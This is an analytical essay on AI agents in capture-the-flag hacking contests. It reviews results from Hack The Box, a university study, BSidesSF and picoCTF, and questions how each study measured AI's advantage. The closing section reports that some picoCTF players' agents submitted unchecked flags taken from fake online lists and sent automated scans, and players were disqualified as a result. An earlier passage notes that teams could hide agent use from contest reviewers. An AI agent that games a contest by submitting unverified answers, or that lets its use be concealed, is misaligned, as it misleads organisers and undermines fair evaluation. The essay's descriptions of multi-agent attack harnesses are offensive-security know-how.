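In November 2025, Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a contest that gave the same 36 challenges to teams that used AI and teams that did not. The AI teams solved about 2.7 times as many challenges on average, but the best human team solved all 36 and the best AI team solved 32. People chose which kind of team to enter, so the averages partly reflect differences between the people in each group. In May 2026, the company ran Project Nightfall, a contest for business teams in which people and agents could play together. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had an account for an agent.

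### How the AI teams played

NeuroGrid was two jeopardy events with separate scoreboards. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* (March 2026) gives their length as 72 hours, though CAI's makers put it at 78. The challenges ranged from Very Easy to Hard and covered nine domains: web, pwn, reversing, crypto, forensics, coding, blockchain, AI, and secure coding, in which players repair a flawed program.

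AI teams had to access the contest through Hack The Box's MCP connection. *Integrating AI tools into cyber team assessments* (b3rt0ll0, 2025) explains that a player generates a personal token to connect an AI tool to the platform. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes adapting the BoxPwnr agent to start the challenge machines and submit flags through this connection.

An MCP connection shows that a team was using software, but not how much of the thinking a person did. Hack The Box describes the AI teams as working with "human-in-the-loop oversight", though its press release says only that they often worked this way. Neither account mentions a limit on how much a person could help.

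The human role varied during 0ca's run, which finished fifth with 38 of 45 flags. A free model, Grok 4.1 Fast, solved the first 8 challenges on six machines running in parallel. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 10 more. 0ca then worked through 5 in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI model, and labels this phase "Human-in-the-Loop". Claude Code added 3, and OpenAI's Codex added 4 on the last day. 0ca calls the whole run free of manual intervention, but also reports encouraging the agents to try new approaches when they gave up. The entry was therefore AI-assisted, and NeuroGrid as a whole is best read as a comparison of assisted and unassisted teams.

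The human-only label is hard to verify, and Hack The Box's report describes no check for chatbot use. If some human teams used chatbots, the contest's results understate the difference AI makes.

### Three ways to average the results

| | Human-only event | AI event |
|---|---|---|
| Registered teams | 1,337 | 156 |
| Teams that attempted a challenge | 958 | 120 |
| Active teams (solved at least one) | 441 | 87 |
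| Average solve rate of active teams | 16% | 27% |
| Most challenges solved by one team | 36 | 32 |

Hack The Box's main figure is that AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of human teams. For each of the 36 challenges, the company divided the share of AI teams that solved it by the share of human teams that did, then averaged the ratios. If 40 percent of AI teams and 20 percent of human teams solved an easy challenge, the ratio would be 2. If 4 percent and 0.5 percent solved a hard one, the ratio would be 8. The average ratio would be 5, although AI teams would have solved only about 2.1 times as many challenges per team.

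Hack The Box chose this method so that popular challenges wouldn't dominate the result, but it gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anyone solved. One secure coding challenge, which asked players to repair the ticketing system of a fictional bus company, had only three human solves, according to diemoeve's *Neurogrid CTF*. Each AI team that solved it, including 0ca's agent, therefore raised the challenge's ratio by about 2.7 and the average for the four secure coding challenges by about 0.7. Secure coding had the highest ratio of any domain, 5.15.

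A simpler comparison is the average number of challenges solved per team. The 87 active AI teams solved 27 percent of the challenges on average, or about 9.7 each. The average falls to about 7.0 when it includes all 120 AI teams that attempted a challenge. The same calculation gives 2.7 for the 958 human teams, so the average AI team solved about 2.7 times as many.

Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI advantage falls to 1.7 times, which is the "70 percent" in Hack The Box's summary. Teams that solved nothing made up 54 percent of the human field and 28 percent of the AI field, so a large part of the headline advantage comes from human teams that tried a challenge but never solved one.

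### Difficulty and domain

| Difficulty | AI solve rate | Human solve rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very Easy | 42.6% | 19.1% | 2.40 |
| Easy | 20.1% | 5.9% | about 3.4 |
| Medium | | | 3.89 |
| Hard | | | 2.97 |

The ratio for Easy comes from dividing the two solve rates, and Hack The Box reported the other ratios. The company interprets the drop from Medium to Hard as a "difficulty ceiling", where challenges demand more creativity than AI has.

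Most of that drop comes from two Hard challenges, Mantra and The Bank That Breathed Numbers, which no AI team solved and which therefore count as zeros in the average. 0ca's account lists eight Hard challenges, and without these two the ratio for Hard rises to about 4.0. Medium had one zero, a pwn challenge called Gemsmith, and without it the ratio for Medium rises to about 4.3. The advantage was therefore nearly the same at both levels on challenges that at least one AI team solved.

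The ratios for individual domains also need careful interpretation, because a low ratio can mean that people, too, are good at the work. After secure coding, the highest ratios were in AI and blockchain, where AI teams did four to five times as well as human teams. The ratio was 2.17 in reversing, 2.09 in coding and 1.68 in forensics. Hack The Box calls coding and reversing "creative" domains and recommends that companies rely on people for such work. But 0ca's free model solved all four coding challenges, including the Hard one. Coding is probably a domain where people are also strong, since many more have practised programming puzzles than have attacked a blockchain.

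### Who chose to enter as an AI team

Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid the "largest controlled comparison" of its kind. The event controlled the challenges and the time limit, but not who entered on each side. A human team needed only to sign up, while an AI entrant had to have an agent or set one up, connect it to the platform and usually pay for a model. The AI event also offered prizes of $50,000 in AI credits, which would attract people who were already building agents. CAI's makers run a company that sells an agent, and 0ca's agent had supported Hack The Box contests for some time.

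Selection of this kind could produce a large gap even if AI were useless. Imagine that strong teams solve 12 challenges and weak teams solve 1, with or without AI. If 10 percent of human teams are strong, the human average is 2.1. If 40 percent of AI teams are strong, because setting up an agent puts off beginners, the AI average is 5.4. The AI teams would then solve 2.6 times as many challenges on average, close to the real figure of 2.7.

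Nobody has published data on the entrants' experience, so the size of this effect is unknown. It could be reversed if many strong players preferred the human event and many AI entrants knew little about security. AI surely helped some teams a great deal. In 0ca's case, software found most of the solutions, and it is hard to believe one person would have solved 30 challenges by hand in the same three days. But 0ca could build an agent and judge when to switch models, so a beginner with the same tools might have done much worse.

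Comparing only active teams excludes people who signed up and barely tried, but it also excludes some evidence that AI helps. If an agent helps a beginner solve one challenge, that beginner stays in the AI average with a very low score, while a similar beginner without an agent solves nothing and drops out of the human average. The 1.7 figure could therefore underestimate AI's effect, just as 2.7 could overestimate it.

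Hack The Box also compared the top teams in each field with one another:

| Teams compared | AI teams | Human teams | Solve-rate ratio | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 120 | 958 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 30 | about 240 | 2.84 | |
| Top 10% | 12 | about 96 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 6 | about 48 | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The team counts assume that the percentages refer to teams that attempted a challenge. Hack The Box treats the rows as career stages, with all teams representing people early in their careers, the top quarter those in mid-career and the top 5 percent the elite. It concludes that AI helps beginners solve more and helps experts work faster. But the rows group teams by their rank in the contest, which didn't measure experience, and "all teams" includes the experts. The narrowing gap is good evidence that AI teams had less of an advantage among high finishers. It doesn't show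 what would happen if a company gave agents to its junior staff. Testing that would require giving AI to some people at random and withholding it from others.

### Speed and parallel work

The speed figures are harder to interpret. Hack The Box compared the median time that teams took on each challenge they solved and found the top AI teams 4.1 times as fast as the top human teams, but it doesn't say when the clock started. If the clock started with the contest, a team could look faster just by running several agents at once. A person who spends an hour on each of ten challenges, one after another, would record times from one to ten hours, with a median of 5.5. Ten copies of an agent that each spend an hour on a different challenge would all record one hour, so the agent would look 5.5 times as fast even though it took just as long on each challenge.

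The top 5 percent of AI teams was only about six teams, very likely including CAI and 0ca. CAI solved 15 challenges in the first hour. 0ca held back the expensive models to save money, then used Codex to solve two Hard and two Medium challenges on the last day. Medians from a group this small depend heavily on how a few people chose to spend their money. Human players had constraints too; diemoeve, for example, played alone and still finished in the top four.

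Accounts differ on whether AI teams were faster across the whole field. Hack The Box's report puts them 43 percent ahead, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were marginally slower on average. Lower-performing AI teams may partly explain the difference. According to Hack The Box's press release, these teams were 12.5 percent slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Both accounts could be right, since a few very slow teams can raise the average time while barely changing the median.

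### The three challenges that no AI team solved

The best human team solved Gemsmith, Mantra and The Bank That Breathed Numbers, which no AI team solved. Two of the three were pwn challenges. 0ca suspects that poor tools were the cause, because a debugger prints so much text that it uses up a model's context. Claude had failed in much the same way earlier in the year, when an animated aquarium used up its context. If 0ca is right, the same models might have solved these challenges with a better harness, but nobody has reported testing this.

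The human field also had eight times as many teams, so it was more likely to include an exceptional one. The 36 to 32 result shows that the best people were ahead of the best AI teams in November 2025, but not that agents lacked some ability those people had. The result also reflects the models available that month, such as Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which much stronger models have since replaced.

### CAI's first place

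CAI won the AI event with 41 of 45 flags and 33,917 points, 1,925 more than the runner-up. The AI team that Hack The Box credits with 32 of 36 challenges is almost certainly CAI. The two scores are consistent if CAI missed one flag in each of four challenges. The company says it won a $50,000 top prize, but 0ca describes $50,000 in AI credits for the top three teams, so CAI may have received only part of the $50,000.

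*Cybersecurity AI*, the paper by CAI's makers, credits the win to endurance. It contrasts CAI's average of 787 points an hour over 43 hours with its rivals' decline. One rival, 0ca, fell from 834 points an hour in the first 12 hours to 163 in the last 24. But CAI slowed even more. It scored 20,842 points in the first six hours, about 3,500 an hour, and then averaged about 350 an hour for the remaining 37. CAI won mainly because of its fast start, although it needed the later points to stay ahead.

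The paper's claim of a twentyfold advantage over people depends on an inconsistency. CAI reached 10,517 points in 64 minutes. According to one passage, 0ca took more than 24 hours to reach the same score, but a later passage attributes that time to "human teams".

Even as a comparison of two AI teams, the figure depends on the score chosen. At 834 points an hour, 0ca would have taken about 12 hours to reach 10,000 points. CAI reached that total in just over one hour, so it was about 12 times as fast at that score, though 0ca had started with a free model.

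### Agents in Project Nightfall

Project Nightfall was the 2026 edition of Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a free yearly contest for companies. It ran from 15 to 20 May and offered more than 50 challenges to teams of up to 30 people, according to Hack The Box's *HTB Global Cyber Skills Benchmark 2026 is here!* It had no separate event for AI teams. The rules allowed AI as a "co-pilot" that could summarize code, write scripts or suggest ideas, but banned autonomous and semi-autonomous solves. Reviewers could look for suspicious timing and ask teams in line for a prize to explain their solutions.

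Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* (August 2026) counts 93 "designated" agent accounts on 54 teams. These made up 2.7 percent of registered accounts, submitted 4.2 percent of the flags and earned 4.6 percent of the points. Seventeen of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100 had at least one agent account.

Hack The Box doesn't explain how it decided which accounts belonged to agents. It may have relied on what teams declared or on how an account connected. Either way, the count probably misses a lot of AI use, because a player could run an agent on a laptop and submit the flag from a personal account. Teams had a reason to do this, since under the rules an agent's account might attract a review. The 4.2 percent is therefore the share of flags submitted from agent accounts, and the share that agents found could be much higher.

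The figures may exaggerate the agents' role in another respect. Only 46 of the 93 accounts were active, so at least eight of the 54 teams had an agent account that did nothing. The counts for the top 25 and top 100 may include such teams. Large teams are also more likely to contain someone who sets up an agent and to finish high for reasons unrelated to agents. Hack The Box acknowledges that the association doesn't prove agents improved anyone's result.

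Nightfall had no human-only field, so its results can't show whether people or AI did better. An August 2026 Help Net Security article is mostly about Nightfall, but the result in its headline, the best human team's lead over the best AI team, comes from NeuroGrid.

### Comparing 2026 with earlier years

Hack The Box compares Nightfall with the two previous editions of the same contest.

| Year | Teams with a full solve | Median time of a solve after the start |
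|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 26.1 hours |
| 2025 | 3 | 16.3 hours |
| 2026 | 15 | 13.8 hours |

Four fifths of the reduction in solve times came between the 2024 and 2025 contests, before Hack The Box made agents easy to connect. The company opened its MCP connection to all players in July 2025, two months after that year's contest. AI may still have contributed to the earlier reduction, because players could already use chatbots and agents of their own.

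The times also depend on which challenges people solved. Adding easy challenges, or attracting more teams that solve only those, would lower the median even if nobody became faster. Hack The Box refers to "a comparable mix of challenge difficulty" beside the chart, but elsewhere on the same page it says the mix changed. It lists preparation, better tools and familiarity with the platform as other likely causes, and says it can't separate their effects using this data.

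The rise from 3 full solves to 15 is more striking, but the contest also grew from four days in 2025, according to CTFtime, to five in 2026. The extra day helps teams with one hard challenge left. Stronger models could also easily account for much of the rise, since a full solve requires solving challenges in every category, and an agent can fill in for a specialist the team lacks.

At least 7 of the 15 teams with full solves had an agent account, because only 8 teams in the top 25 lacked one.

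## Four agents on the challenges of an on-site contest

Tang and colleagues studied how people use AI in a CTF at a university contest in September 2025. They surveyed 41 of the 95 participants, recorded what 38 of them asked an AI assistant to do, and gave the same 17 challenges to four autonomous agents. The best agent scored 4,900 points, enough for second place, though it ran after the contest had ended. Players often handed whole challenges to the assistant, with much weaker results. The researchers mainly attribute this to the players' prompts, but the players also had a more limited tool and probably an older model.

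### The contest and the assistant

Tang and colleagues don't name the contest, but the details match TribeCTF 2025, which the university William & Mary held on its Virginia campus on 27 and 28 September. William & Mary's *Code, Crack, Conquer* (2025) lists teams from nine universities. The 17 new challenges, nine easy, six medium and two hard, were worth 7,700 points in total. Tang and colleagues rate most of them slightly harder than those at CSAW. They put the playing time at 24 hours, although TribeCTF's published timetable allows almost 27.

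Many of the 41 people in the study were beginners. Seventeen had never played in a CTF, and only three rated themselves highly enough to count as experts.

The assistant, CTFriend, was a chat website built for the study. It offered several Claude models and could search a library of security documents. It suggested commands and wrote code, but players ran these on their own computers, pasted back the output and submitted the flags themselves. The researchers logged every prompt and reply, collecting 2,299 messages from 38 people. The logs don't include some AI use, because William & Mary also let the study's participants use other AI tools.

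### Placing the agents on the scoreboard

The four agents were Claude Code, two research agents built for CTFs (one from New York University and one from the makers of Cybench), and a proprietary security agent. Each ran with three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5, for a total of 12 configurations.

Tang and colleagues write that they ran the agents "in parallel" with the human contest, but the best runs must have come after it. Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* dates the model's release to 29 September, the day after TribeCTF ended. The researchers also found the proprietary agent through NeuroGrid, held that November. By then, players could have posted solutions online. There is no evidence that the agents found any, but such help can affect results. When Lee and colleagues told an agent not to use prior knowledge of an archived benchmark, it solved 29 percent fewer challenges.

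Each agent got the same descriptions and files as the players, and could connect to copies of the remote services. It had three attempts at each challenge, with a higher spending limit each time ($3, $5 and $10 for Sonnet 4.5). An agent earned the challenge's usual points if any attempt succeeded. Because the points were fixed, adding an agent to the scoreboard didn't change any human team's score.

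The second place is a simulated rank, like GPT-4's 135th place on the 2023 CSAW challenges. The published solve rates imply 43 human teams, so the agent would have come second of 44. It faced no deadline and never had to decide which challenges to abandon while rivals were gaining points. Its own developers ran it on a 64-core server. The researchers gave Claude Code a different advantage by trying six versions of its prompt and reporting the best one.

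The winning configuration cost about $96. (The paper's introduction gives $96.32 and its results section gives $95.32, which fits the average costs listed for each category.) Tang and colleagues report that it reached 4,900 points in roughly four hours, about a fifth of the human runtime. They calculated this by adding up the agent's time on each challenge, but their average times for the 17 challenges total 14.7 hours. The two figures are compatible only if the four hours exclude most of the time spent on the five challenges the agent failed. A live team can't leave that time out, because it doesn't know beforehand which challenges it will fail. But it could have run 17 copies of the agent at once and finished in much less than 14.7 hours.

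### Harness against model

| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 solved, 4,900 points | 10 solved, 4,300 | 3 solved, 1,100 |
| Claude Code | 11 solved, 4,600 | 8 solved, 3,500 | 3 solved, 1,100 |
| NYU agent | 7 solved, 3,000 | 4 solved, 1,400 | 3 solved, 1,100 |
| Cybench agent | 3 solved, 900 | 2 solved, 600 | 1 solved, 300 |

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 would have tied for third place with a human team, and the proprietary agent with Opus 4.1 would have come fifth. The paper gives the NYU agent's best score as 4,300 points, but its seven solves were five easy challenges, one medium and one hard, which add up to 3,000.

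Sonnet 4.5 beat the more expensive Opus 4.1 in every harness. The proprietary agent's run with Opus cost about $420. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 specifically to find and repair security flaws, and reported that it did better on Cybench with one attempt per challenge than Opus 4.1 did with ten.

Tang and colleagues attribute the two leading agents' success to long-range planning and flexible tools. These agents typed commands into a terminal, installed whatever they needed and dealt with problems as they came up. The NYU and Cybench agents relied more on special functions written by their developers, such as one for reading files instead of the ordinary Linux command. The proprietary agent's developers believe that models handle the ordinary commands better because these appear so often in training data. A fixed set of tools can also make a challenge impossible. The NYU agent failed both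 web challenges largely because its network tool couldn't hold a continuing exchange with a website.

This freedom made little difference to Haiku 3.5, which solved three challenges in each of three harnesses. A model has to build on its earlier steps to benefit from a terminal and a long run, but in the logs Haiku repeatedly returned to the challenge description and started again, losing its progress.

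The paper's results don't show that the model mattered more than the harness, though it concludes that the model is the "dominant bottleneck". Cybench's agent solved at most three challenges with any model, and Haiku solved at most three in any harness. Across the 12 configurations' 204 attempts, counting three tries at the same challenge as one, the harness accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in results, the model for about 9 percent, and the challenge itself for 44 percent.

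Some of the harness effect may come from how the study ran the agents. Cybench's agent with Sonnet 4.5 spent only about $2 of its $18 allowance per challenge, even though it failed 14 of the 17. Something other than the budget must have stopped it, perhaps a step limit. The effects of planning and tools also can't be separated, because the two leading agents had both and nobody tested either agent without planning or without tools. All the models came from Anthropic, which also makes Claude Code, so Claude Code's lead might have been smaller with another company's models.

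Evidence from programming tasks suggests the pattern depends on how close a model is to solving the problem. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey of agent harnesses, reports that GPT-4o solved between 23 and 39 percent of the tasks on one benchmark, depending on the harness. For the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73 to 78 percent. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three newer models in three harnesses and found that the harness explained 0.3 percent of the variation in success, while the model explained 2.7 percent. A good harness probably helps most when a model can almost solve a task. Haiku was too far from solving most TribeCTF challenges to benefit, while the newest models can often succeed with a simple harness.

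Sonnet 4.5 is no longer among those models. Epoch AI ranked it second of 142 when it came out and has since ranked it 77th of 241.

### What people and agents found hard

The solve rates for individual challenges show differences in both directions:

| Challenge | Human teams that solved it | Agent configurations that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| O3, logic | 19 of 43 | 11 of 12 |
| W2, web | 2 of 43 | 4 of 12 |
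| C1, crypto | 27 of 43 | 4 of 12 |
| R2, reversing | 15 of 43 | 3 of 12 |
| R3, reversing | 1 of 43 | 0 of 12 |

O3 was the challenge most clearly harder for people. More than half of the human teams failed to solve it, while all but one of the agent configurations succeeded. C1 looks harder for agents, but that result depends on which agents the researchers chose to test. Four configurations solved it, including three of the four that used Sonnet 4.5. The strongest agent solved both C1 and R2. It failed only two challenges that any human team solved, R3 and one from the mixed category, and only one human team solved each. No agent or human team solved the three other challenges it failed.

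The differences between categories are also smaller than they appear in the paper. It reports that agents led by 55.62 percentage points in the mixed category and trailed by 10.47 in reversing, but these figures are sums of the gaps on individual challenges. On average, agents led by about 11 points per challenge in the mixed category and trailed by about 3.5 in reversing, and a gap that small is weak evidence that reversing favours people.

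Agents did best when they could read a file, write a program and run it, as in many cryptography challenges. They had more trouble when a solution required several tools or a long exchange with another system. Their logs also show them misunderstanding challenges. On one coding challenge, Claude Code misread the story that described the problem, then kept rewriting the same faulty solution until it ran out of time.

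In R3, a small practical obstacle stopped the proprietary agent. The challenge was a program that opened a window and revealed the flag when someone entered the right password. The agent's computer had no display, so the program wouldn't start, and the agent used up its budget trying to make it run.

Its developers later returned to R3 and the other four challenges it had failed, this time with a person watching, which the paper calls "pair hacking". The person told the agent to study the program's code without running it, gave it a list of common passwords that a firewall had blocked, and got it to look at more of the code. The agent then worked out that it had to reproduce thousands of calls to a random-number function, and found the flag. The pair also solved one other challenge, raising the score to 5,700 points, which would have put the entry first.

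That entry was AI-assisted, and it had extra attempts at challenges the agent was known to have failed. Without a comparison run, it is unclear whether another autonomous attempt would have solved either one. Some of the person's help was getting around problems with the test computer. Still, the advice on R3 was brief, and the agent did most of the remaining work.

### How players used the assistant

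Before the contest, 80 percent of the participants expected to work with AI by trial and error. In the logs, the most common approach was to delegate, usually by pasting in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this".

According to the study's summary, teams handed over larger tasks as the contest went on, but its appendix limits this to lower-scoring teams and people with less experience of AI. Early in the contest, these players might ask which command would produce a particular output. Later, or on a harder challenge, they were more likely to ask, "What should I try next?" Higher-scoring teams gave the assistant whole challenges at the start, perhaps to collect the easy points, and later divided the work into smaller tasks.

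Players rarely stopped to check what the assistant told them. The median time between a suggested command and the player's message with its output was 23 seconds, and players almost never rejected a command. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed six of the logs and thought these players did little more than pass text between the model and the computer. When the assistant started with a wrong approach, players with little security knowledge tended to follow it. Stronger players gave the model new information by describing what they had noticed, such as a deliberate delay in a server's replies.

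Some weaker players resubmitted the same challenge, hoping for a better answer. Tang and colleagues compare this to playing a slot machine and report a success rate of 13 percent, but their appendix defines the same figure as the share of these requests that failed. It is therefore unclear how well the tactic worked.

People with more AI experience succeeded in 62 percent of the tasks whose outcome was known, compared with 27 percent for those with less. But the study measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, so the experienced group may also have known more about security. Only three people had good security knowledge but little AI experience, and two of them solved at most one challenge. One researcher classified all the conversations and later rechecked 50 of them, which tests that person's consistency but not whether someone else would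 have agreed.

One participant with no CTF experience did well by asking the assistant to explain things and using the answers to ask better questions, finishing with the second-highest score among the players who knew nothing about the field. But participants lowered their expectations of AI after the contest, and *William and Mary TribeCTF reflection* describes the assistant as neither very helpful nor interactive.

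Tang and colleagues argue that people were often the bottleneck because autonomous agents did much better with the same models, but the models probably weren't the same. The study lists Sonnet 4.5 among those available in CTFriend, but Anthropic hadn't released it when the contest ended, so unless the researchers had early access, the players used an older model. Opus 4.1 was already available and solved 10 challenges in the proprietary agent, so better use of AI could still have helped many teams. But players also had to run every command themselves, a drawback CTFriend shared with the chat window that Anthropic's staff used at picoCTF.

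## BSidesSF and picoCTF in 2026

By March 2026, six months after TribeCTF, many competitors had agents that ran commands for them. At two well-known contests, the top teams all finished with the same score because they had solved every challenge. Sixteen teams did this at BSidesSF 2026 and at least fifty at picoCTF. The BSidesSF winner published its agent, and another competitor described how teams used their agents. picoCTF's organizers have six years of data on many thousands of players, but couldn't see which tools those players used.

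### Sixteen full solves at BSidesSF

BSidesSF holds a 48-hour jeopardy contest with challenges of easy to medium difficulty. CTFtime's *BSidesSF CTF 2026* (2026) lists 688 teams, with 16 tied on 6,244 points. Include Security reports that these 16 solved every challenge and that each challenge had at least 25 solves. In 2025, only the winning team came close to solving all of that year's challenges.

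The Include Security writer doesn't think the challenges had become much easier. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex solved all of them except a few that involved searching public sources. They solved binary exploitation challenges that the writer thinks would almost certainly have gone unsolved a year earlier. The comparison with 2025 depends on this one account, because CTFtime's *BSidesSF 2025 CTF* (2025) has no final scoreboard. The writer came fifth in 2025 playing alone, and estimates that the same effort without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026. The team that finished 75th had 3,379 points, just over half the maximum.

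The hard challenges at BSidesSF ended up being worth little. The competition uses dynamic scoring, and its hardest challenges can be worth up to ten times as much as its easiest, but by the end the 52 challenges were worth an average of only 120 points each. Most scores in the lower half of the table are exact multiples of 100, which suggests that 100 was the minimum and that most challenges had dropped to that value. Include Security's team came 17th, 179 points behind the leaders, so it had probably missed only one challenge.

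The writer also reports that the top ten teams had fully automated their solving and that most challenges were solved within minutes of their release. The winner's published system supports the automation claim for one of the ten teams, but the claim about the other nine rests on a rival's account. Having an agent didn't guarantee a high place. A team called BoxPwnr, which is also the name of 0ca's agent, finished 37th with 4,879 points.

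### The winning agent

Veria Labs, a company that builds AI agents to find security flaws, won the contest. Its founders were already expert players, and their CTF team ranked first in the United States in 2024 and 2025. According to Veria Labs' *CTF Agent*, they built the system in a weekend and used it to solve all 52 challenges.

The system checks the contest website for new challenges every five seconds. By default, it starts five solvers for each challenge: Claude Opus 4.6 at two levels of effort, and three OpenAI models of different sizes. Each solver works in its own isolated Linux environment with security tools, and they all keep trying until one finds the flag. The smallest model would probably finish first on an easy challenge like the invented Lost Receipt, while a hard challenge gives the slower models time to reason further.

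Another language model, the coordinator, reads the solvers' logs while they work. If one solver finds something useful, such as the encryption scheme a program uses, the coordinator can pass it to the others or write new instructions for a solver that is stuck. The example command on Veria Labs' page limits the system to ten challenges at a time, which would mean up to 50 solvers running at once.

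Veria Labs calls the system autonomous, but a person can send hints to a solver during a contest. The company doesn't say whether anyone did so at BSidesSF. If someone did, the winning entry was an AI-assisted team by the stricter definition, although the agent could evidently work mostly without help.

### Why money decides the order

Among teams that solve every challenge, rank depends on how quickly each one finishes its slowest challenge, and running more agents per challenge makes a long delay less likely. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of getting stuck for hours on any given challenge, a team with one agent per challenge has a 93 percent chance of getting stuck on at least one of the 52 (1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93). With two independent agents per challenge the risk is 12 percent, and with five it is about 1 in 60,000. Real agents tend to get stuck on the same challenges, which makes the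 benefit smaller and is a good reason to mix models from different companies, as Veria Labs did.

The agents and the computers they run on cost money, and Include Security concludes that beating the other leading teams takes "more agents, better agents, and better CPUs". Placement affects a team's CTFtime world ranking as well as who wins the $1,500 first prize. Veria Labs received 50 ranking points and the 16th-placed team 26.6, although both had solved the same challenges.

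Money and computing power determined the order among teams that could already solve nearly everything, but money mattered much less for getting near the top. Include Security's writer used a $100-a-month subscription, which had just enough capacity for the weekend, and the team still finished in the top 2.5 percent.

At harder contests, spending might also determine how many challenges a team can solve. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a former member of several leading teams, calls open contests "pay-to-win". Its author describes a routine that became easy to set up after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. A team starts one agent per challenge, lets the agents run for an hour, then has people work on whatever is left. The author expects that a team able to run OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro for 48 hours on the hardest kind of Hack The Box challenge would have a good chance of solving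 it. The essay gives no costs or success rates, so it is hard to tell how many more challenges a team could solve by spending another thousand dollars.

### Six years of picoCTF

Carnegie Mellon's picoCTF, where Claude finished 297th in 2025, draws a much broader field than BSidesSF. In 2026 it had 14,286 participants, including 4,338 middle and high school students. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares that year's results with those of the previous five years, particularly for teams ranked 6th to 50th, which are strong but just below the best.

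| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th | Top teams finishing within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

The top fifty teams all solved every challenge in 2026, the fastest in less than eight hours. They had no more time than teams in previous years, since the contest lasted ten days in both 2025 and 2026 and fourteen days before that.

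For the strongest teams, most of the change happened in 2026, although Kearns and colleagues date it from 2023. The solve rate for teams ranked 6–50 was lower in each year from 2023 to 2025 than in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and then jumped in 2026. That timing fits the accounts from BSidesSF players better than a 2023 start does, since they say that agents improved sharply around the end of 2025.

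The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. This figure uses only the fastest team's time on each challenge, so a handful of automated teams could have caused the whole drop while everyone else worked at their usual speed. For the same reason, it can't be compared with the most of a day that a "typical competitor" would once have needed, although Kearns and colleagues make that comparison.

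The change also reached ordinary players. On average, 5 to 7 percent of the field had solved a given hard challenge, and that share rose above 18 percent. Nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge, compared with 20 to 26 percent in 2021, 2023 and 2024. Among US middle and high school teams, the share that solved at least one rose from about a fifth to a half within a year.

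### Easier challenges, leaked flags or stronger players

Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most plausible cause, but they had no record of what software people ran on their own computers. They argue for this by rejecting three other explanations.

The 2026 picoCTF challenges may have been easier than earlier ones, and picoCTF's data alone can't easily rule this out. The team reports that the 2026 challenges were as complex as earlier ones and used kinds of flaw that had once gone unsolved for days. But the paper includes no independent measure of difficulty, such as ratings from experts who hadn't seen the results. The claim that such flaws went unsolved for days also fits poorly with the paper's own data, in which the median time to first solve was 340 minutes or less every year.

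Earlier results show that the choice of challenges can greatly affect solve rates. The solve rate for teams ranked 6–50 rose by 21 percentage points between 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released, compared with 19 points between 2025 and 2026. The 2026 contest also introduced a blockchain track, whose two hard challenges had 950 and 1,022 solves, not far below the 1,144 and 1,344 for its two medium ones. AI may have narrowed that gap, or the hard challenges may not have been very hard.

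Other contests provide better evidence against the explanation that challenges got easier. Full solves also rose sharply at BSidesSF and at Hack The Box's yearly contest for companies, where different people wrote the challenges. *The Death of the CTF* (2026) found that the time to first solve on Hack The Box's practice machines also fell after language models became available, by between 27 and 67 percent depending on difficulty. It is unlikely that all these challenge writers started writing easier challenges at about the same time.

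Leaked flags are much easier to rule out, at least for the top teams. Kearns and colleagues explain that leaks normally produce a cluster of late solves among weaker teams, whereas in 2026 the fast solves began as soon as the contest opened. A leak before the opening could have produced early solves, but a team that already had all the flags could have submitted them within minutes, and more than four fifths of the top teams needed over a day to finish. Leaks could still have added some solves lower down the scoreboard, where the paper gives less detail.

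The argument against stronger players as the explanation is the weakest of the three. Kearns and colleagues say that a more talented field would have improved uniformly. Instead, newcomers did better while returning players stopped moving up the rankings. Of the players who returned in 2022, 84 percent improved their percentile rank, compared with 41 percent of those who returned after 2023.

But stronger newcomers would produce the same pattern. A player who beats 70 of 100 rivals in her first year could improve and still beat only 40 the next year, if 30 of the beginners she would have beaten arrive already better than she is. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge this effect but consider a gap of 43 points too large for it to explain. They suspect that some returning players relied on AI and learned less. The two groups aren't closely matched, though. picoCTF had an expanded beginner track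 in 2022, and if that attracted more beginners, returning players would have risen in the rankings without improving.

A change in who entered could also have affected the averages. Anthropic counted 10,460 registered teams in 2025, while Carnegie Mellon counted 2,978 teams in 2026, though they may have used different counting rules. If thousands of casual teams stayed away, the share of the field solving hard challenges would have risen without anyone becoming more skilled.

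Neither point can explain the top fifty teams' perfect scores or the sudden improvement among school teams. Without AI, those results would have required thousands of students to become much better at security within a year. AI is therefore very likely the main cause, but the data can't show how many players ran agents and how many pasted challenges into a chatbot. Researchers could test the difficulty explanation directly by giving similar players hard challenges from 2021 and 2026 in a supervised room without AI.

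### Fabricated flags found online

Some picoCTF players let their agents submit flags without checking them. The contest's logs contain automated scans and wrong answers sent faster than a person could send them, and the organizers disqualified some participants for such behaviour. Several players then told the organizers by email or on Discord that their agents had searched the web, found fake lists of flags for particular challenges, and submitted flags from those lists.

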